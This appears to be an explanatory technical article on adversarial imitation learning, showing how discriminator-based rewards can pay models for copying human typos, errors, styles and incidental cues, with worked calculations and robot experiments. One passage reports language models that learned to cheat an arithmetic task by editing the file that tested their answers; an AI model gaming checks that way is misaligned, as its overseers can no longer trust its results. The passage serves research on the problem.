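# How differences between demonstrators and human mistakes enter rewards learned by a discriminator

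## How a discriminator turns human demonstrations into a reward

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. It suits tasks that are easier for people to perform than to write a scoring rule for, such as opening a door with a robot hand or answering a question helpfully. One family of methods, adversarial imitation learning, gets its scoring rule from a classifier called the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the recordings from the system's own attempts, and the system earns reward for attempts that the discriminator classifies as recordings.

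*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a mid-sized language model to fix bugs, using 22,000 broken Python programs from programming competitions, each paired with a human programmer's fix. In one training set-up, the model wrote a fix, and a second model read the problem, the broken program and the fix, then estimated the probability that a human had written the fix. That probability was the whole reward, and no test checked whether the repaired program worked. The second model kept retraining on the first model's latest fixes, so a trick that worked once could not earn reward for long.

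### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and reward. At each moment the system is in a state (for a robot, the positions of its joints and of the objects around it) and takes an action, such as a motor command. The policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, and it assigns every action a probability in each state. Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is a recorded example of the task, such as a robot trajectory or a written answer. The demonstrator who produced it can be a person, but in much of the research it is another trained policy.

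Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, set the pattern for the field with a method now known by its initials, GAIL. They compare policies by their occupancy measure, which counts how often a policy visits each pair of state and action:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that visits every state-action pair as often as the demonstrator does has the demonstrator's policy. The discriminator can therefore work on single state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. This result assumes that the demonstrator acts on the current state alone. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*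 that people often don't. The control device, earlier actions and the history of the attempt may all influence what a person does next.

With D(s, a) as the probability that a pair comes from a demonstration, the loop runs like this:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Update the discriminator with a gradient step that lowers the cross-entropy loss, L(D) = −E_demo[log D(s, a)] − E_policy[log(1 − D(s, a))], where E stands for an average over demonstrations or over policy output. The first term grows when D is low on a real demonstration, the second when D is high on something the policy did.
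3. Give each pair in the policy's trajectories the reward r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a)).
4. Update the policy, so that actions followed by a high total of reward become more likely. Ho and Ermon use an algorithm that caps how far the policy can move in one step, because the reward estimates are noisy. An optional bonus for randomness discourages the policy from settling on one action too early.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

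(Ho and Ermon's own D is the probability of policy output, so their formulas have D and 1 − D the other way round.)

Step 4 uses the total of later rewards, so an action can earn credit for the states it leads to. A robot that strays from the states its demonstrators visited is rewarded for returning to them, even if no demonstration shows that recovery.

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure walk. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, often from a handful of trajectories. The demonstrators were policies that the researchers had first trained on each task's true reward, not people. Each task had one competent demonstrator, so the experiments did not test what happens when demonstrators differ in skill or make human mistakes.

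### Choosing the reward formula

Step 3 leaves some freedom. Damani and colleagues use D itself. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use log D. A fourth option, log D − log(1 − D), comes from a robot-control method called AIRL, and Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, derive the same formula for whole written answers. With natural logarithms, the four give these rewards:

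| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0.00 | 2.20 |

All four rewards rise with D, so they rank any two samples the same way, but they differ in where the incentive is strong. The log D reward mostly encourages the policy to move away from behaviour that is plainly its own, while −log(1 − D) mostly encourages it to move from behaviour that could equally have come from either source to behaviour that looks very much like a demonstration. FAIRL instead uses a reward that peaks somewhat below D = 0.5 and turns steeply negative where demonstrations dominate, on the theory that the policy will then approach the demonstrated behaviour from outside.

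The sign of the reward also affects what the policy learns, independently of imitation. −log(1 − D) is always positive, so each extra step adds reward, which encourages the policy to prolong the episode. log D is always negative, which favours ending early. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices. They saw this effect in five tasks with synthetic demonstrations, where an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops its object. The positive reward did much better there, apparently in large part because the policy received reward for each step it stayed upright. Its advantage disappeared once they added an artificial end state that corrects for episode length. −log(1 − D) did better than the AIRL formula on the two tasks with human demonstrations, but worse with synthetic ones.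 Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that two tasks are limited evidence, but the result is a reason not to assume that conclusions from synthetic demonstrations apply to human ones.

Researchers are still looking for better reward formulas. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and recombine candidates, then scored each by how closely the trained policy matched the demonstrations. They found one that beat the standard choices on held-out tasks, again with synthetic demonstrators. But every formula in this line of work takes the discriminator's estimate as its only input. A new formula can therefore change how strongly the reward pushes the policy to reduce a difference between its output and the demonstrations, but it can't distinguish differences in quality from differences in personal style.

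### The same loop on text

A language model fits this scheme with little change. In Sun and van der Schaar's account, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the old text with that token added. One could run GAIL on these state-action pairs, but it is more common to treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. The discriminator then takes a prompt x and a finished response y, and the response gets one reward, computed from D(x, y). Because each response gets only one reward whatever its length, the sign of the reward formula no longer favors long or short responses, although D can still introduce a preference for either.

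Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, applied an early version to conversation, using film and television subtitles as the human data. Each round updated the discriminator five times and then the dialogue model once. The model's reward was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a reply was human. Scoring only whole replies was a problem because every word in a reply got the same reward. If a human answers "what's your name" with "I am John" and the model answers "I don't know", the low reward falls equally on all three of the model's words, although "I" was a good start. To score unfinished replies, Li and colleagues had the model complete each one five times and averaged the discriminator's scores.

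Training was also fragile. If the dialogue model's replies got worse for a while, the discriminator could easily identify them and gave them all low scores, so the model couldn't learn what a good reply looked like. Li and colleagues made training more stable by adding an ordinary training step on the human reply after each reward update. Current systems usually start from a model that already writes well and penalise it for drifting far from that starting point.

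### Origin is not quality

Li and colleagues added an ordinary training step that language-model developers now call supervised fine-tuning. It maximises the average of log π(y | x) over the demonstrations, which raises the probability of the exact words the demonstrators wrote. The model produces no answers of its own during this training, so none are scored. Roboticists call the same procedure behavioural cloning, and its known weakness is that errors compound. One wrong move takes the policy into a state that no demonstrator visited, where it is more likely to err again. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. With a discriminator reward, the policy also trains on states it reaches itself, because the discriminator scores what the policy does.

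Reward models trained on human preferences also score the model's own answers, but they learn from a different kind of label. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model r then learns to make that choice likely under the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the response the annotator picked, y⁻ the other one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Annotators can be careless or biased, but each label does record somebody's judgement of quality.

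A discriminator's labels record where each sample came from, not how good it is, so a clumsy human fix is labeled "demonstration" and an elegant machine fix is labeled "policy output". Pairing the data doesn't change this. Wiliński and colleagues show that a preference-style loss can use demonstrations as the winners and policy samples as the losers. A sufficiently flexible score trained this way ranks responses by how much likelier they are to come from the demonstrator than from the policy. The paper also describes an earlier method by Sun and van der Schaar, meant to reduce the problem, in which the discriminator compares answers from the original model with answers from the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Both sets are machine-written, so the discriminator has less chance to learn the difference between human and machine writing.

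Whether an output came from a demonstrator or the policy can still be a useful stand-in for its quality, if the demonstrators are good and the policy is bad in ways the discriminator can detect. In one case with human data, the bug-fixing experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a model on the discriminator reward alone. The model learned to make small, local edits as human programmers do, but its fixes were correct no more often than before. The size of an edit is visible in the text, but the discriminator would have had to infer whether the program now worked. If it had been able to do that, its reward would have served the same purpose as a set of tests.

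### What a set of human demonstrations mixes

If the label means "a human did this", the reward can depend on anything that distinguishes human recordings, and those recordings reflect much more than competence.

Demonstrators differ in skill. Mandlekar and colleagues had six people steer simulated robot arms by remote control, two of them experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. A policy cloned from the experienced pair's recordings moved a drinks can into the right bin in 83% of trials, compared with 57% for one cloned from the inexperienced pair's. The figures for fitting a square nut onto a rod were 59% and 22%. Writers vary as well. For an experiment on story writing, Damani and colleagues ranked human stories from Reddit by their readers' scores and kept only the high-scoring ones.

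Style is a regular way of doing the task that works about as well as the alternatives. One operator may grip the can from above and another from the side. In text, style shows in vocabulary and choice of subject. The software company Databricks had its staff write databricks-dolly-15k, a collection of instructions and answers, in 2023, and cautioned that it probably reflects their interests and word choices. Thousands of employees contributed, according to the dataset's entry in the TensorFlow catalogue, so it contains many styles.

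A slip is an occasional, unintended error. For example, an operator closes the robot's gripper without grasping the object and tries again, or a Databricks employee leaves a typo in an answer.

A suboptimal habit is a regular way of acting that does the task worse than the demonstrator could. Orsini and colleagues give the example of a person who holds the robot still while thinking about the next move. "Do nothing" then becomes by far the most common action recorded in that state, and the useful action becomes rare. A writer who could answer directly but restates the question before every answer has a similar habit.

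Recording conditions add differences unrelated to the demonstrator's ability or character. In two of the tasks that Orsini and colleagues studied, opening a door and hammering a nail, the human operators decided when to stop, whereas the policy always ran for exactly 200 steps, so it could not match the lengths of the recordings however well it performed the task. Similarly, in the bug-fixing data, the human fixes contained only finished code, while the model wrote out its reasoning first. A discriminator given both in full could have separated them by the presence of reasoning alone, so Damani and colleagues removed the reasoning from the discriminator's input.

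The reasoning text would have been an incidental cue, which is a feature that separates demonstrations from policy output but has no bearing on success at the task. Style and recording conditions are the obvious sources of such cues. A harmless mistake can also be one, like a typo in a comment beside working code. Whether a feature is a cue depends on the policy as much as on the demonstrators. For example, a favourite phrase of Databricks employees stops being a cue once the model uses it as often as they do. Raw text contains many cues, and Damani and colleagues warn that a discriminator can use any statistical difference it finds there, including wordiness, vocabulary and formatting.

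## What the reward pays for when demonstrators differ and err

A short calculation shows how much reward a difference between human and machine output earns. It assumes unlimited data and a discriminator flexible enough to represent any function. In this ideal case, the reward depends only on how often demonstrators and the policy each do something, not on whether it is correct.

### The best possible discriminator

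Let x stand for one sample, either a state-action pair or a whole answer to a given prompt. Write ρ_E(x) for how often x occurs in the demonstrations and ρ_π(x) for how often it occurs in the policy's output, with both scaled to add up to 1. (The E stands for "expert", the field's usual word for a demonstrator, however inexpert.) Lowering the cross-entropy loss means raising, at every x,

ρ_E(x) log D(x) + ρ_π(x) log(1 − D(x)).

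An unrestricted discriminator can choose D separately for each x. The derivative with respect to D is ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D), and setting it to zero gives the best choice:

D*(x) = ρ_E(x) / (ρ_E(x) + ρ_π(x)).

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced this style of training for models that generate data such as images, proved the result. It becomes easier to read after a rearrangement:

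log[D* / (1 − D*)] = log[ρ_E / ρ_π].

The left side is the logit, the number a classifier computes before converting it to a probability. For an ideal discriminator, the logit is the logarithm of the ratio between how often humans do something and how often the policy does it. If humans do it three times as often as the policy, D* is 0.75, and if they do it a third as often, D* is 0.25.

A typo can receive a higher reward than a correct answer. If humans make a certain typo in 2% of answers and the policy makes it in 0.1%, the ratio of human to policy frequency is 20, and the optimal discriminator's output, D*, is 0.95. If both give the right answer 90% of the time, the ratio for being right is 1 and D* is 0.5. Any reward that rises with D therefore encourages the policy to do more of whatever humans do more often than it does, including making errors. This incentive shrinks as the policy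 catches up and disappears when the two frequencies are equal. If the policy goes on to exceed the human frequency, the same behaviour receives a below-average reward.

In robot control the log-ratio splits into two parts, because the frequency of a state-action pair is the frequency of the state times the probability of the action in it:

log[ρ_E(s, a) / ρ_π(s, a)] = log[ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s)] + log[π_E(a | s) / π(a | s)].

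The last term compares actions, while the one before it compares how often humans and the policy reach the state. For example, an operator may sometimes close the gripper beside the can instead of around it. A policy that never misses never visits the state "gripper closed and empty", so the ratio of human to policy visits is high there. The operator's next move, opening the gripper and trying again, is worth learning. But the state itself also carries reward, and policy training credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so training can also reinforce the miss that leads there.

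### Several demonstrators in one dataset

When several people contribute, ρ_E is a weighted average of their individual frequencies:

ρ_E(x) = w₁ρ₁(x) + w₂ρ₂(x) + … + wₙρₙ(x).

Here wᵢ is demonstrator i's share of the data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2022) derives the optimal discriminator for a weighted mix of data sources, which has the same form as before but with the weighted sum in place of ρ_E. If training on robot data draws evenly from all recorded state-action pairs, an operator who takes twice as long as another over the task supplies twice as many pairs and so gets twice the weight.

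The demonstrators affect the discriminator's target only through this sum. The reward for a certain mistake is therefore the same whether every demonstrator makes it a fifth of the time or a fifth of the demonstrators make it every time.

In a hypothetical example, half the demonstrations come from a careful writer, who is right 95% of the time and makes typos in 2% of answers. The other half come from a hasty writer, who is right 50% of the time and makes typos in 38%. The policy starts out better than the two writers' average, with 90% of its answers right and typos in 1%. For both writers and the policy, typos are equally common in right and wrong answers.

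The frequency of wrong answers with a typo is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 for the careful writer and 0.50 × 0.38 = 0.19 for the hasty writer, an average of 0.0955. The policy's frequency is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, so D* = 0.0955 / (0.0955 + 0.001), or about 0.99. The rest of the table is calculated the same way. Its last column shows D* after each of the policy's frequencies has moved halfway to the human one.

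| Kind of answer | Human frequency | Policy frequency at start | D* at start | D* halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no typo | 62.05% | 89.1% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Right, with typo | 10.45% | 0.9% | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Wrong, no typo | 17.95% | 9.9% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Wrong, with typo | 9.55% | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The policy already gives clean, correct answers more often than the human demonstrators do, so such an answer is evidence that a machine wrote it. The reward is therefore lowest for the best kind of answer and highest for the worst kind, even when the discriminator is perfect and the demonstrators are right most of the time.

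The table also doesn't show that pooling the data creates a connection between typos and wrong answers that neither writer has individually. The hasty writer, who is wrong half the time, produces 95% of the answers with a typo, so 48% of human answers with a typo are wrong, compared with 22% of those without one. Both mistakes appear in 9.55% of human answers, compared with the 5.5% expected if typos and errors were independent in the pool. The reward therefore includes a bonus for making both mistakes at once, since being wrong adds 0.96 to the logit of an answer without a typo but 2.11 to the logit of an answer with one.

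Correcting everyone's spelling before the discriminator sees the answers would remove the reward for typos, but not the reward for wrong answers. D* would then be 0.73 for wrong answers and 0.45 for right ones, because the humans are wrong more often than the policy.

### Parity and what happens beyond it

When the discriminator is refitted as the policy changes, the differences in reward between kinds of answer shrink as the policy approaches the human frequencies. Halfway there, D* for a wrong answer with a typo has dropped from 0.99 to 0.66. At parity, D* is 0.5 for all four kinds of answer, so the policy can't gain reward by favoring any of them. By then, imitating the humans has lowered the policy's accuracy by 17.5 percentage points, to 72.5%, and it makes typos in 20% of answers.

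A policy could match both totals, with 72.5% of its answers right and typos in 20%, and still produce too few answers with both faults if typos and errors occurred independently. D* for those answers would still be 0.63, and the reward would keep favoring them until typos and errors occurred together as often as they do in the pool. The policy would then behave as if it tossed a coin before each answer to choose which writer to imitate.

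Parity can also help. If the policy started at 40% correct, right answers would be under-represented relative to the demonstrations and would receive more reward than wrong ones until the policy reached 72.5%, the average of the pool. A policy that started above that average would be pulled down to it.

A frozen discriminator has no such stopping point. Its scores stay at the values in the "D* at start" column however the policy changes. With D itself as the reward, the average reward is 0.44 at the start, 0.56 when the policy reaches parity and 0.99 if every answer is wrong and has a typo. The last policy earns the highest frozen reward, though no human writes like that. A discriminator refitted on that policy's output would give its answers a D* of 0.09. Researchers have measured this kind of exploitation of a frozen reward in text.

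Damani and colleagues saw a rise and fall of this sort on an arithmetic task for which another language model wrote the demonstrations. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, but it could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. About 10% of the demonstrations cheated. Models that were fine-tuned on the demonstrations and then trained on the test result cheated in more than 96% of answers. When the researchers multiplied the test result by the score of a refitted discriminator, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%. They suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator classified it as machine output.

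That fits the theory of parity, but the final rate of cheating doesn't quite fit. If 10% of demonstrations cheat and only 1% of the policy's answers do, an ideal discriminator would score cheating at roughly 0.9 and push the policy to cheat more often. The training set-up may explain part of the gap. Half of the policy samples for each discriminator update were drawn from the whole run so far, which would include answers from the period of heavy cheating. A policy that rarely cheats also has few chances to learn that cheating is rewarded.

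### Two forks and a mixed-up route

Pooling demonstrators causes a different problem when a task takes several steps. Suppose demonstrator A turns left at two successive forks, while demonstrator B turns right at both. Each supplies half the recordings, and the state at the second fork doesn't show which way the traveller turned at the first.

In the pooled data, left and right are equally common at each fork. A policy that chooses between them with equal probability, independently at each fork, produces exactly the same frequencies, so D* is 0.5 for every state-action pair. But half of its runs turn left at one fork and right at the other, which neither demonstrator ever did.

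The policy can't avoid this by settling on A's route. If it always turned left, D* would be 0.33 for left turns and close to 1 for the first right turn it tried, so the reward would push it back towards mixing. The one-to-one match between occupancy measures and policies that Ho and Ermon rely on still holds, and the policy that matches the pooled data is the coin-tosser. But no policy that acts on the current state alone can describe A and B together, because the choice at the second fork depends on who is travelling.

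A discriminator that saw whole runs would give left-left and right-right a D* of 0.67 and the mixed routes a D* of 0. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) prove that, on a broad family of measures, two policies differ at least as much in their whole trajectories as in their average state-action pairs. In the fork example, the trajectories differ even though the average state-action pairs are the same.

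How much this matters depends on the task. If success is a sum of rewards for individual state-action pairs, the coin-tosser does as well on average as A and B, because it visits the same pairs equally often. It can do worse if success depends on the combination of turns. Suppose the left turns lead to a metric bolt and a metric nut, the right turns lead to imperial ones, and the robot's state doesn't record what it is carrying. Half of its runs would then end with a bolt and nut that don't fit each other. Language models mostly avoid this form of the problem, because their state includes all the text so far and the discriminator usually reads the finished answer.

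### What the choice of reward formula changes

Each common reward formula corresponds to a divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The basic one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log[p(x) / q(x)],

which is zero only when p and q are identical. The order matters, because the average runs over p. Imitation researchers call KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π) the forward divergence and KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) the reverse one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their even mix m = (ρ_E + ρ_π)/2:

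JS = ½ KL(ρ_E‖m) + ½ KL(ρ_π‖m).

It treats the two distributions alike and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

With an ideal discriminator, the AIRL reward, log D − log(1 − D), equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π). Its average over the policy's output is −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), so maximising the reward minimises the reverse KL divergence, as Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) showed in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*.

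The formula −log(1 − D) leads to the Jensen–Shannon divergence less directly. The discriminator's objective has a maximum of 2·JS − log 4, which the policy is trained to lower. While the discriminator stays fixed, the policy can affect only one part of the objective, its own average of log(1 − D). Rewarding −log(1 − D) therefore reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, provided the discriminator is refitted after every small step. Damani and colleagues calculate the average reward itself as log 2 − KL(ρ_π‖m), which contains only one of the two Jensen–Shannon terms.

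Sources disagree about which divergence log D corresponds to. Ghasemipour and colleagues treat log D as the GAIL reward and match it to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whereas Chirra and colleagues match that divergence to −log(1 − D) and list log D under an unnamed divergence. Damani and colleagues use plain D as a reward, which corresponds to another divergence, Vincze–Le Cam, the sum of (ρ_E − ρ_π)²/(ρ_E + ρ_π) over all samples. Orsini and colleagues note that in robot control these correspondences also assume that all episodes have the same length.

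All of these divergences reach their minimum at the same place, where ρ_π equals ρ_E. Switching formula therefore doesn't move parity. In the two-writer example, a policy that can match the humans exactly, with an ideal discriminator throughout, ends at 72.5% correct under any of them. What changes is the strength of the pull on the way there, as the starting rewards for the four kinds of answer show:

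| Kind of answer | D | log D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no typo | 0.41 | −0.89 | 0.53 | −0.36 |
| Right, with typo | 0.92 | −0.08 | 2.53 | 2.45 |
| Wrong, no typo | 0.64 | −0.44 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, with typo | 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.57 | 4.56 |

Under −log(1 − D) and the AIRL formula, a wrong answer with a typo gets a far higher reward than anything else, and its reward would be higher still if the policy made that combination of errors more rarely. These rewards have no upper limit, so the rarest human faults can get the largest rewards. D and log D level off near their maximum values. With log D, the wrong answer with a typo gets only 0.07 more than the right answer with one.

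The FAIRL formula, which Ghasemipour and colleagues derive from the forward divergence, reverses this order. Here it would give about −435 to a wrong answer with a typo and +0.25 to a clean, correct one. The penalty depends on how often humans gave an answer relative to the policy, not on whether the answer is wrong. An unusually good answer that humans gave 95 times as often as the policy would get the same −435.

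The reverse divergence penalises a policy only slightly for leaving out a rare human behaviour but infinitely for inventing one, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence penalises both equally. Suppose 5% of demonstrations have some feature, and the policy never shows it but otherwise matches the humans. Its reverse divergence from them is 0.051 and its Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.018. If the policy instead reproduces all the human behaviour, but 5% of its output is something no human ever did, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is still 0.018 while the reverse divergence is infinite.

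Researchers call the reverse divergence mode-seeking because a policy that can't cover everything the demonstrators do will concentrate on some of it and drop the rest. This can filter out rare slips, but also minority styles, since the 5% in the calculation could be a common typo or the technique of the one skilled operator in the group. A habit that half the demonstrators share is too common to be filtered out this way.

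A small penalty for omitting a behaviour also doesn't mean that the policy will always omit it. The policy is rewarded only for what it does itself, so if it never tries a behaviour that appears in 5% of demonstrations, it never learns that the behaviour is rewarded. If the behaviour appears in 0.1% of the policy's output, the ratio of demonstrator to policy frequency is 50, and both −log(1 − D) and the AIRL formula give a reward of about 3.9 each time. Whether a rare human error spreads can therefore depend on whether the policy happens to produce it during training.

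### When the policy cannot match the humans

Real policies can't represent every distribution of actions, so the choice of divergence affects which policy training produces. Ke and colleagues describe demonstrators who steer around a tree, half to the left and half to the right. If the policy can only draw its steering angle from a single bell curve of fixed width, it has to pick one side or aim between them, at the tree.

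The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the demonstrators can be lower for a policy that sometimes hits the tree than for one that never does. It is 0.216 for a policy that always goes left, but only 0.164 for one that goes left in 30% of runs, right in 30% and into the tree in 40%. Always going left would have the lower divergence only if the other policy crashed in more than 50% of runs. The reverse KL divergence is 0.69 for always going left and infinite for any policy that ever crashes, because no demonstrator crashed.

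Ke and colleagues found the same pattern in two tiny simulated problems with artificial demonstrators, where they could check every policy. The reverse divergence selected a policy that copied one of the demonstrated choices. The Jensen–Shannon and forward divergences selected policies that mixed the choices and sometimes took the undesirable one, although the Jensen–Shannon result depended on how noisy the policies were. Their larger robot simulations don't settle whether the pattern holds more widely, because the demonstrations came from a trained policy with a single way of doing each task.

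A limit on the policy doesn't necessarily protect its accuracy. Suppose the policy in the two-writer example runs a spell-checker and can't make typos. It can still change how often it is right, and training reaches equilibrium only when typo-free right answers and typo-free wrong answers have the same D*. This happens when 77.6% of the policy's answers are correct, with D* at 0.44 for both kinds. Preventing typos entirely therefore avoids about 5 of the 17.5 percentage points of accuracy that the policy would otherwise lose.

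The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model also stops the policy short of parity. With the AIRL reward and a penalty of weight β on the divergence from the starting policy π₀, the best policy is proportional to

ρ_E^(1/(1+β)) · π₀^(β/(1+β)),

a compromise between the humans and the starting point. At β = 1 the example policy settles at 84% correct, with typos in 4% of answers. As β approaches zero it goes all the way to 72.5% and 20%. Damani and colleagues, whose reward has a different scale, set the weight to 0.001 for story writing and to zero for their other two tasks. A stronger penalty guards against copied errors and obstructs copied skills by the same formula.

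### When the demonstrations are few

The frequencies in D* are those of infinitely many demonstrations. With a finite sample, how the reward treats rare errors depends heavily on chance. An error that humans make 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 demonstrations and an 8% chance of appearing three or more times. Orsini and colleagues used 11 recordings per task, so an error in just one recording looks like something demonstrators do 9% of the time.

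Ho and Ermon point out that in large spaces, most state-action pairs never appear in a finite set of demonstrations, so a policy that matched the demonstrations exactly could never visit them, merely for lack of data. The problem is worse for long written answers, because hardly any answer occurs twice. A flexible discriminator can memorise the demonstrations and give everything else a score near zero. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) traces this kind of failure to using a finite-sample objective in place of the theoretical one.

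Perfect separation is also possible with unlimited data, if humans and the policy never produce the same thing. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves that when the two distributions occupy separate regions, there is a discriminator with 100% accuracy that is completely flat within each region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is then at its maximum of log 2, even if the regions almost touch. The policy's good and bad attempts all get the same score, so it has nothing to learn from. A single incidental cue can be enough to cause this. If every human answer came with a signature and no machine answer did, an ideal discriminator would score all machine answers at zero, whether or not they contained typos.

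Developers keep the discriminator from becoming too accurate. Damani and colleagues update theirs only when its accuracy on the latest batch falls below 80%. Such a discriminator no longer computes the exact frequency ratio but generalises from the features it has learned so far. It can therefore reward features that are easy to detect, such as spelling or length, well before it rewards correctness.

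## Incidental cues and human timing in robot control

The features easiest to detect can have nothing to do with the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms on recordings of people and found that the discriminators had memorised the positions of irrelevant blocks on the table.

### Blocks that nobody had to touch

People steered the simulated arms with a 3D motion controller, opening and closing the gripper with its buttons, and recorded 100 demonstrations for each task. The discriminator received single camera images without the actions, and the policy's reward was −log(1 − D). The researchers measured success with a separate score that gave one point for every step the arm spent in the goal condition, up to 200. The imitation methods had no access to this score.

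In the simplest task, the arm had to lift a red cube, and plain GAIL learned to do this reasonably well. Żołna and colleagues then added a blue block and a green block to the table. A policy cloned from the demonstrations did about as well as before, but every version of GAIL did worse.

The blocks start in a new arrangement each time, so the policy's own episodes almost never repeat the 100 arrangements in the demonstrations. A discriminator that memorises those arrangements can classify every image correctly, regardless of what the arm is doing.

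As a control, the researchers started the policy's training episodes from arrangements found in the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could not use the positions to tell the robot from the demonstrators. A version of GAIL that also stopped episodes early did much better than it had when trained from fresh arrangements, even though the evaluation still used fresh ones. The researchers also recorded 25 more demonstrations that they did not use for training. As training went on, the discriminator's output approached 1 for the 100 training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 for the 25 new ones, which means it was classifying human demonstrations as the robot's behavior.

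To see how a perfect cue would affect the policy, the researchers replaced the discriminator with a rule that gave 1 to every demonstration image and 0 to every policy image. A policy can still learn something from these rewards, because the training algorithm also stores the demonstrations and learns that their states are worth reaching. On plain lifting, the policy scored about half as much as TRAIL, the method the paper proposes. With the extra blocks, it averaged fewer than 5 points out of 200.

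In another experiment, the gripper in the demonstrations was a different shade from the one the policy controlled, as might happen when a real robot gets scratched and worn after the demonstrations are recorded. GAIL with early stopping got worse at lifting in this experiment too, although the researchers already randomly varied the images' brightness and contrast.

The two cues need different fixes. The discriminator can memorise the arrangements because there are only 100 demonstrations. With unlimited data, humans and policy would face the same range of arrangements, so the positions would not help to tell them apart. More recordings with the wrong gripper wouldn't help, because its colour would still identify a demonstration. Held-out recordings wouldn't expose the problem either, because they would show the same gripper.

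Neither cue comes from the operators' skill or mistakes. A trained policy recorded in the same 100 arrangements would presumably have produced the same cues. The experiments show how a discriminator treats an irrelevant difference in real human recordings, whatever its source.

### Why a cue gains weight as the policy improves

Suppose an image shows a task feature t, such as the gripper closed around the red cube, and a cue c, such as the position of the blue block, and that the two are independent. The ratio that an ideal discriminator estimates is then a product:

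ρ_E / ρ_π = [ρ_E(t) / ρ_π(t)] × [ρ_E(c) / ρ_π(c)].

Early in training, the policy rarely grasps the cube, so either factor separates its images from the demonstrations. As the policy improves, the first factor moves towards 1 and the second does not change, so any accuracy the discriminator still has must come from the cue. Żołna and colleagues give this as the reason that rewards become uninformative and performance falls just as the policy is getting good, though researchers training language models have reported the opposite order.

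If the policy controls the cue, as with a typo or a favourite phrase, it can copy the cue until the second factor also reaches 1. A robot can't change its gripper's colour or choose where the blocks start, so the difference remains and also shrinks the reward for everything else. With an ideal discriminator, −log(1 − D*) equals log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π). Suppose humans and the policy produce a good grasp equally often, but humans produce a clumsy one a tenth as often as the policy. Without a cue, the good grasp earns 0.69 and the clumsy one 0.10. If a cue is 100 times as common in policy images as in human ones, the rewards drop to 0.010 and 0.001, and the advantage of grasping well shrinks from 0.60 to 0.009.

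The AIRL formula, log D − log(1 − D), should be safer if the discriminator has learned both factors, because the cue then subtracts the same amount from both grasps and leaves the difference between them unchanged. But a discriminator that already classifies every image correctly from the blue block has almost no loss left to reduce, so training teaches it very little about the cube.

Żołna and colleagues add that this may make imitation harder than image generation, where the method originated. An image generator controls every pixel its discriminator receives, whereas a robot controls only part of the scene.

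### Unlearning the cue

TRAIL changes how the discriminator trains. It needs two collections of images, one from demonstrations and one from the policy's episodes, that differ only in irrelevant ways. Żołna and colleagues call these constraining sets, and by default they use the first ten images of every episode, when neither the person nor the robot has done anything useful yet. Each update then goes as follows:

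1. Take a batch of ordinary images and compute the usual objective, G = Σ [log D(demonstration image) + log(1 − D(policy image))], which the discriminator tries to raise.
2. Take a second batch from the constraining sets, half from each, and measure how often the discriminator classifies these images correctly.
3. If it is right at least half the time, compute G on the second batch too and subtract it. The update now pushes the discriminator to get these images wrong.
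4. If it is right less than half the time, leave the second batch out.

The blue block is as visible in the first image as in the fiftieth, so a discriminator that relies on it will also classify the first images correctly, and step 3 will penalise it. The first images don't show a cube hanging in the air, so the discriminator can still reward that. Nobody has to list the cues beforehand. The method relies on the network generalising from early images to later ones, because the objective doesn't strictly prevent the network from ignoring the blocks at the start of an episode and using them afterwards.

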